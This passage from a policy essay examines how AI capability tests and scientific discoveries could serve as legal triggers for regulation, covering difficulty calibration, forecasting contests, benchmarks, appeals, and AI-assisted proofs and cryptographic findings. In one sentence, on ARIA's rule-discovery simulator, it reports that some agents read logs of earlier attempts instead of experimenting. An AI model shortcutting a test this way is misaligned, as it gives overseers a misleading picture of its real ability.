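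Some difficulty figures were still in use ten years later. Gorham and Reynolds checked 6,691 questions against later results and found that 21.7% had become significantly easier and 19.4% significantly harder. These changes almost cancelled out, so the average difficulty hardly changed. NCSBN also removed two or three hundred questions a year because candidates' answers no longer fitted the predictions.

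Regulators would find this much harder with AI models, partly because there are far fewer of them to test. More than 50,000 people from the reference group took the registered nurses' exam in the summer of 2003, while Epoch AI's entire list has 248 models. Many of those are variants of one another, so their answers are less independent than those of 248 strangers. Running one model 500 times doesn't help much, because that is like giving the exam to the same nurse 500 times. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* cites simulations of calibrating large question banks on few models as a reason to check whether the estimates can be trusted.

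AI models also change much faster than nursing graduates. If no model in the reference group can answer a set of questions, the method gives all those questions the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a stronger new model will quickly reach those questions, and the test then can't be used to rank them by difficulty. A law on the most advanced models needs precision at this level. The researchers recommend updating the calibration regularly.

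The changes may not cancel out as they did in nursing. When developers train new models to reason at length, mathematics questions may become much easier while questions about obscure facts stay as hard as before. An official who kept the old difficulty figures would overestimate or underestimate the new models' ability, depending on the mix of questions.

Officials could calibrate every new question without showing it to any company by running it offline on a collection of downloadable models. Unlike human test-takers, these models would not change from year to year. But they would fall behind the most capable models, so the hardest questions would still have to be run on the leading companies' models. Difficulty ratings by people, or by a language model as in ADeLe, avoid the shortage of test-takers but may not match how hard the questions are for models.

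If the scale did hold steady, a cutoff tied to a dangerous level of ability could stay fixed, and would continue to cover an old model after better ones came out. That would be an important advantage over the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. NCSBN's board similarly sets the nursing exam's passing standard at the minimum ability that a new nurse needs to practise safely. The board reviews the standard every three years, but doesn't raise it just because a year's graduates are unusually good. According to Kaplan's *NCLEX Pass Rates 2026*, the current standard stays in place until the end of March 2029.

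### Questions about the future

The surest way to keep answers out of the training data is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which AI bots and professional forecasters estimate the chances of future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question.

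To compare two teams on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus looks at the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{score} = 100\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

A score of −0.26 means that where the professionals gave the right outcome a 60% probability, the bots would typically have given it 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03, which is equivalent to the professionals giving 60% and the bots 49%.

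| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is effectively a tie, since luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. The best professionals may still have an edge, since four of the ten ranked above every bot.

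A legislator might want a trigger that fires when AI forecasts as well as the best people, but when it fired would depend on how the law defined "as well as". If it fired whenever the professionals no longer had a significant lead over the bots, it would have fired at the end of 2024, switched off for the next two seasons and come on again in spring 2026. It would have fired in late 2024 because the result was too noisy to separate the teams, not because the bots were especially good. If it fired only when the bots had a significant lead, it still wouldn't have fired. A law could reduce the noise by requiring more questions, but someone would have to pay professionals to answer them all.

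Forecasting contests are also slow. The summer questions opened in May, and Wilson published the results on December 1. Over those seven months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games rose from under 1% to 79%. The contests also make it hard to decide whom to regulate. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring contest, mostly from large companies' models plus their own software for searching the news and combining forecasts. The score measures the whole bot, but a law on frontier models would presumably put the duties on the company that made the model.

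Metaculus includes a team of human professionals because forecasting scores have no natural scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) observes that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be compared with each other. Having professionals answer the same questions at the same time makes different seasons roughly comparable, as long as the professionals stay equally good. If they begin to rely on AI, the comparison will be harder to interpret.

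ForecastBench, a rival test, saves money by reusing an older human baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, about different events, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every year. The published scale can also shift, as it can with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points within four months because the scale's reference point had moved, even though their underlying score had not changed.

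### Refreshed questions and generated games

For most abilities, regulators can't rely on future events to supply the answers, so someone has to write new questions. The test *LiveBench* regularly adds questions based on recent sources and scores the answers automatically. *LiveBench* describes itself as "contamination-limited", a suitably modest term because a question is no longer new once a model has answered it.

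LiveBench's developers overhauled the benchmark around the end of 2025, partly to reduce gaming. AIgazine then reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.20, followed by GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 75.63 and Gemini 3 Pro at 75.22. A regulatory cutoff of 75 would have covered all three models, but raising it to 76 would have left only Claude Opus 4.5. That model's average included 63.33 in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming task on its own, and 94.52 in mathematics, so the mathematics questions were close to saturated even though they were new.

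Mathematicians have tried the same approach at a much higher level with First Proof, which poses unpublished research problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model solved "six or seven" of the ten problems in the second batch. That range is acceptable in a research result, but if a law had set its cutoff at seven, the developer's duties would have depended on whether the doubtful answer counted as correct.

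Writing new problems by hand takes a lot of expert time. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this time by using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write simplified versions of popular games. It selects games from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games, that a person can play for a few minutes without special knowledge. An automatic check looks for bugs in each simplified version, and a person plays it and asks for changes until it works. The average game takes about 30 minutes to make, so the first 100 took roughly 50 hours, compared with thousands for FrontierCode. A tenth of the games are public, and the rest are kept private.

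To set a human baseline, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes. A model's score on each game is a percentage of the median human score, and its overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages. In February 2026 the best of seven models scored 8.5% of the human level. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games, and took 12 to 18 times as long as people did. These figures are probably far out of date, given the results on ARC-AGI-3 later that year.

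The overall result depends heavily on the value that replaces a zero, as it does with Fourati's stricter AGI scores. Ying and colleagues count any score below 1% as 1%, so a model that matched the median person on 65 games and made no progress on the other 35 would score about 20%. With a floor of 0.1%, the same model would score about 9%.

The games are also less new than they look. People who compared clips of the rebuilt games with the originals rated the mechanics as very similar (85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games). The researchers wanted realistic games, but a model may know the rules of a famous game from its training data even if it has never seen this version. The project lets people add new twists to each game, which would help. A regulator might also be uneasy about a test written by one of the companies it regulates, or by that company's model. There is no sign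 that this affected the results here, since the top six models' scores were too close to separate.

Human scores make it easier to compare one year's games with the next. If a new set is harder, people also do worse on it, so the models' scores relative to theirs need not fall. But the comparison depends on the human sample, and each game had about 11 players, which is few for a median that could determine a company's duties. The comparison also works only if whatever makes a game harder for people makes it equally harder for models.

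Officials could also run the same older AI models on both sets of questions, as they could with the two versions of FrontierCode. Suppose a downloadable model scored 60% on last year's 200 questions and scores 54% on this year's. If the new set is harder, a cutoff of 70% should come down to about 65%. But with 200 questions in each set, a gap of up to about ten points could be due to chance, so this one result isn't enough to show that the difficulty has changed. Officials would need longer tests and several reference models with different strengths before changing the cutoff.

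### Foreseeing, reproducing and appealing a result

A company can prepare for a test without knowing the questions, as nursing candidates do. NCSBN publishes the content plan, the stopping rules and the passing standard, which is the same for every candidate. A regulator could also release retired questions with their difficulty figures, so that developers could estimate their models' ability in-house. A developer whose estimate was far below the cutoff could plan with some confidence, while one close to it would have to plan for both outcomes. An adaptive test would therefore give developers less certainty than a compute threshold but more than a forecasting contest, since nobody can know in advance which events Metaculus will ask about or how well the professional forecasters will do.

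Reproducing the result is more complicated because language models don't always give the same answer twice. In the four-question example, a model with an ability of 0.82 would get the last question wrong 36% of the time, and the test would then have continued with different questions. A second run is therefore a new measurement, which should usually agree with the first within the margin of error. But if officials keep the questions, answers, difficulty figures and test setup, anyone with access to that record can reproduce the calculation exactly and check that the rules led to the stated result.

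Some tests can't be repeated fairly. Once the event in a forecasting question has happened, for example, a bot that searches the web can look up the answer. Regulators would have to rely on the original record or wait for another season of questions.

Existing exams suggest how an appeal could work. Some nursing regulators let candidates who failed review and challenge the questions they got wrong, according to NCSBN's *You've Completed the NCLEX*. Washington Administrative Code's *Examination appeal procedures*, a rule for a different licensed occupation, gives candidates 30 days to request a review. It requires "clear and convincing evidence" of a grading error, and the state considers the challenge only if a corrected score would change the outcome. That last condition would prevent many disputes over AI tests, since a company well above the cutoff would gain nothing by challenging one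 question.

This correction is harder to make in an adaptive test. Suppose a company shows that the fourth question in the example was faulty. Without it, the estimate is 0.63 and the interval runs from −0.26 to 1.52, so the test no longer gives a verdict. The fair remedy is to ask the model more questions rather than declare it exempt. On a very short test, almost any successful challenge would leave the result unsettled, which is another reason to set a generous minimum length.

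Every appeal also uses up questions, because the company's lawyers and engineers have to see the ones they are challenging. An agency would still have enough questions if it had a bank of 1,650 or could generate a game in half an hour, but not if it relied on ten research-level mathematics problems. In that case, it could show the disputed problems only to an independent expert, if the courts allowed it to withhold them from the company.

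Companies will only appeal when a test wrongly brings their models under the law. If a test wrongly exempts a model, the people at risk don't know which questions it answered and have no test result to challenge. A law that lets developers appeal would also need to let officials order a retest, for example when a model proves more capable in use than in the test.

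## Using new discoveries as evidence of generality

Most test questions need an author who already knows the answer. Some researchers would judge an AI system by its discoveries instead, since a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years is very unlikely to have been in the training data. Making a discovery is the most demanding form of the novelty criterion, and AI systems began to meet it in 2026.

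### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define the idea exactly in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended if the artifacts it produces, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or game strategies, stay both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts is written $\ell(t,T)$.

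The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always makes the later ones easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading another laboratory's papers. With invented errors, it might look like this:

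| The student has read | Error on paper 2 | Error on paper 3 | Error on paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Papers 1 and 2 | | 4 | 6 |
| Papers 1 to 3 | | | 4 |

The observer's prediction errors grow along each row, so the work is novel, and shrink down each column, so it is learnable. A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise, nothing that follows is more surprising. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, what it shows is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

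No regulator could confirm the first condition from a finite record, because it covers everything the system will ever produce. Hughes and colleagues therefore also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a time limit. For example, AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns simulated games, produces little that is new after about a month of training.

### The choice of observer

The same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, kept surprising professionals with strategies they could learn from. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would not be surprised. An average player would be surprised, but would eventually be unable to learn from the program's games.

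A law would have to name the observer, and each choice has drawbacks. Experts are expensive and disagree with one another. Hughes and colleagues suggest language models as one possible judge, but a better model would predict more of a system's output, so less of it would count as surprising. Replacing the judge could therefore take a system out of the law's scope.

The learnability condition poses a different problem. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system may be unsafe once its products become too complex for people to understand. At that point it also stops being open-ended to human observers, so a law that covered only open-ended systems would stop applying to it just as people lost the ability to oversee it. A legal trigger would be better without this condition, with experts judging only whether a result is new and correct.

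A system can also be open-ended without being general. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended although it could only play Go. They argue that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended because developers trained them on fixed datasets. A law based on their definition would have covered AlphaGo and missed GPT-4. A system that keeps making discoveries can also be bad at some things within its field. Other researchers found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

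*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same definition but places current systems on a continuum from fixed models to fully open-ended agents, with models that have added memory somewhere between. This is probably more accurate, but someone would still have to choose where on the continuum legal duties begin.

### The 1911 test

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a test with a definite answer. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said a system that could do this would be AGI.

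Several groups have started building the kind of model the test needs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. By the usual estimate, that took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Their experience shows how hard it is to keep the future out:

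- Some documents carry the wrong date, and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes. An earlier version of the model knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one knows some details of the Second World War.
- Scanned text is full of errors. For the same amount of compute, a model trained on conventional scans achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Newer transcription software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.
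- Training the model to hold a conversation involved a modern model, Claude, as judge and conversation partner, which influenced its style and could pass on later ideas.

Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Microsoft's small Phi-4 was trained on about 10 trillion, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less text than a 1930 one. A company could not retrain its best model on historical text alone, so it would have to submit a much weaker substitute. If the substitute failed, officials would learn little about the model the company sells.

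The examiners would also have to avoid giving hints. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, a starting point of general relativity. That year he also published a calculation that gave half the bending of starlight the finished theory predicts. The examiners would have to decide whether to include these papers, and whether a system that got no further than they did would pass.

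Early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that had puzzled physicists and the lift thought experiment that later helped Einstein. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea, but it usually just imitated the language of old physics.

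In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that more text would not be enough. Einstein had very little data, so he can't have reached the theory just by finding patterns in data, and logic only gives the consequences of assumptions that someone has already made. Zahavy thinks a language model could work out those consequences but could not make the jump to new assumptions. The proofs of late 2026 don't refute this, because they answered questions that people had already posed precisely.

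This also makes the 1911 test a poor legal trigger. A system could be dangerous long before it could invent a new theory of gravity, because finding a flaw in a security system doesn't require that kind of conceptual leap. 张 reports that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, while the historical models were still failing.

A regulator would do better to test for discovery in an invented world. ARIA (2026), a British public research agency, hides a set of rules in a simulator and has AI agents work them out by experiment. This prevents later history from leaking in, and companies can enter the models they sell. Other leaks are still possible. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting.

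### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also covered a broader version of the conjecture (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

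Verification was very quick for a result of this size. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof of the original conjecture the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture, but they did not have to read 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both results and a 76,000-line version that followed on 25 November.

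The proof shows how much the learnability condition could matter. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the first version unreadable to humans. The second version is less than 0.5% as long, so mathematicians have a better chance of learning from it. Both versions prove the same theorem, but under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the case for calling the system open-ended may have become stronger within five days.

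Alpöge's guidance was substantial. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of Alpöge's account, the search began in an easier setting, and Alpöge then moved it to one where combining two ideas seemed possible. Claude made an important suggestion near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that the collaboration took months and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. But Yates expects people to remember the proof as when AI overtook humans in perhaps their hardest mental work. Both could be right, since a system can be better than any mathematician at most steps and still need one to choose the direction.

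The Lean check confirms that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's or how much of Anthropic's computing power the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose the amount of computing power. A regulator would want both facts to judge what an ordinary customer could do with the same model.

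### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", meaning that they produce infinite speeds. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent. OpenAI had the entire proof checked in Lean.

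Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about related work with Alpöge. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), their work built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, and Buckmaster said they had Lean-verified proofs of three results. They held back a fourth because the computer had not finished checking it.

Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says the prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Live Science and KDnuggets, 2026) reports both accounts.

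The two accounts leave open the possibility of a tip, because people can hear that a method is promising without seeing any of the work. Such a tip could save a lot of time. Suppose a problem has 200 plausible methods, only one of which works, and a team of agents needs 88 hours to try each. The team would need about a year on average without a tip, but less than four days with one. The final proof would be the same either way, but it would be much stronger evidence of independent research ability if the team had no tip.

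### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

The discovery is harder to verify than a proof. A computer can confirm that the DNA sequences exist and compare them with known ones, but biologists need laboratory experiments to learn what the enzymes do. The enzymes' function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

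Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, as The New York Times (September 2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

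If Anthropic is right, the two groups found the same system independently. That would make the discovery more credible, although Claude would not have been the first to make it. If people steered the agents towards it, the agents deserve less credit for the idea, whether or not anyone had seen the Copenhagen work.

### Contamination by unpublished work

These disputes over contamination are harder to settle than disputes over leaked benchmark questions. An auditor can search training data for a published question, but unpublished work may exist only in private conversations. It can affect a result if a developer trains on it, an agent finds it in a file, or a person uses it to decide where the agents should look.

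Each route leaves different evidence. If the developer finished training a model before the researchers shared their work, the model can't have learned it in training. Complete logs would show what the agents read and what instructions they received. Neither the training date nor the logs would show why an employee chose a particular problem or method, so an investigator would have to interview the people involved. Researchers could help by depositing dated, sealed copies of their unpublished results, which would at least prove which results each of them had by a given date.

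How much the source of the key idea matters depends on the law's purpose. If the law regulates systems that can do research on their own, the source could decide the case. If it addresses what people can do with a model, then a model that turns a vague tip into a proof of a famous theorem is powerful enough to warrant attention, and an official could act before knowing who deserves the credit.

As with test scores, a legal trigger based on discoveries would reverse companies' incentives. A developer that now emphasises how much its model did alone would have reason to credit its mathematicians with more of the work, and outsiders would find that account just as hard to check.

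### The attack on HAWK

Some discoveries are dangerous in themselves. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious flaw.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (July 2026) revealed that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. If the strength were 128 bits, for example, an attack would take about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, or roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic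 revealed the attack.

Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the discovery did some good and probably no harm. If banks had been using the method and a criminal had found the flaw, a trigger based on that discovery would have fired when the criminal already had the attack. Even if the discoverer had been honest, everyone using the method would have had to replace it before someone else found the same flaw.

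Many companies and criminal groups could also have afforded the attack if they had access to a similar model. Duties such as restricting access or monitoring use would therefore have had to apply before the discovery, based on other evidence. Officials could get some of that evidence by having models attack deliberately weakened codes whose flaws the examiners know.

### Discovery as a trigger

Discoveries have a clear advantage over fixed tests because they don't run out. When one problem is solved, others remain, and harder ones still separate the best systems from the rest. This is true only if the law doesn't specify which problems count. A trigger that named the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would rely on a fixed list of only seven tasks.

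New discoveries also arrive irregularly. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that a week before the proof, forecasters expected one around 2035. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to settle the hypothesis, but that attempt failed, though it produced a new related result. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) counts the Riemann proof, two proofs about algebraic complexity and many solved combinatorial conjectures within ten days in November. Officials could not have planned for that month or treated the quieter months before it as reassuring.

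Another reason a lack of discoveries is weak evidence is that a few failures can be due to chance. If a system has a 10% chance of solving any famous problem it attempts, it has a 59% chance of solving none in five attempts. Companies also rarely publish their failures, so an outsider who sees one success doesn't know whether it took five attempts or 5,000.

People disagree about how far a discovery in one field predicts ability in others. Yudkowsky says a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the warning sign people had most often named in advance, and he expects the methods behind it to work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Marcus denies that the proof means AGI has arrived, because a human still had to guide the process. Yudkowsky's inference is plausible for work that a computer can score, such as finding software flaws, but weaker for biology, where experiments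 are slow and results are harder to interpret. Officials would learn more by testing the same model in those fields than by arguing about what the theorem implies.

It can also be unclear whom to regulate. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old generated some of the November results by running a custom AI pipeline from a laptop. A frontier developer's duties would make little sense for a school student, but the company that supplied the underlying model may not have known what the student was doing with it.

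A discovery is a better reason to examine a model than to impose duties automatically. The EU's scientific panel could cite a discovery when it alerts the Commission to a model. The Commission could then ask for the logs and run its own tests, so a single discovery, such as a new theorem, would not have to show by itself that the model was general or dangerous.

New discoveries can serve as evidence only if somebody announces them. Anthropic chose to publish the HAWK attack, but a company that expected an investigation might publish less or wait longer. A law could require developers to privately report certain results, such as attacks on widely used encryption, within days of confirming them. That would cover discoveries by a company's own staff, but not those that a customer makes with the company's model and keeps secret.
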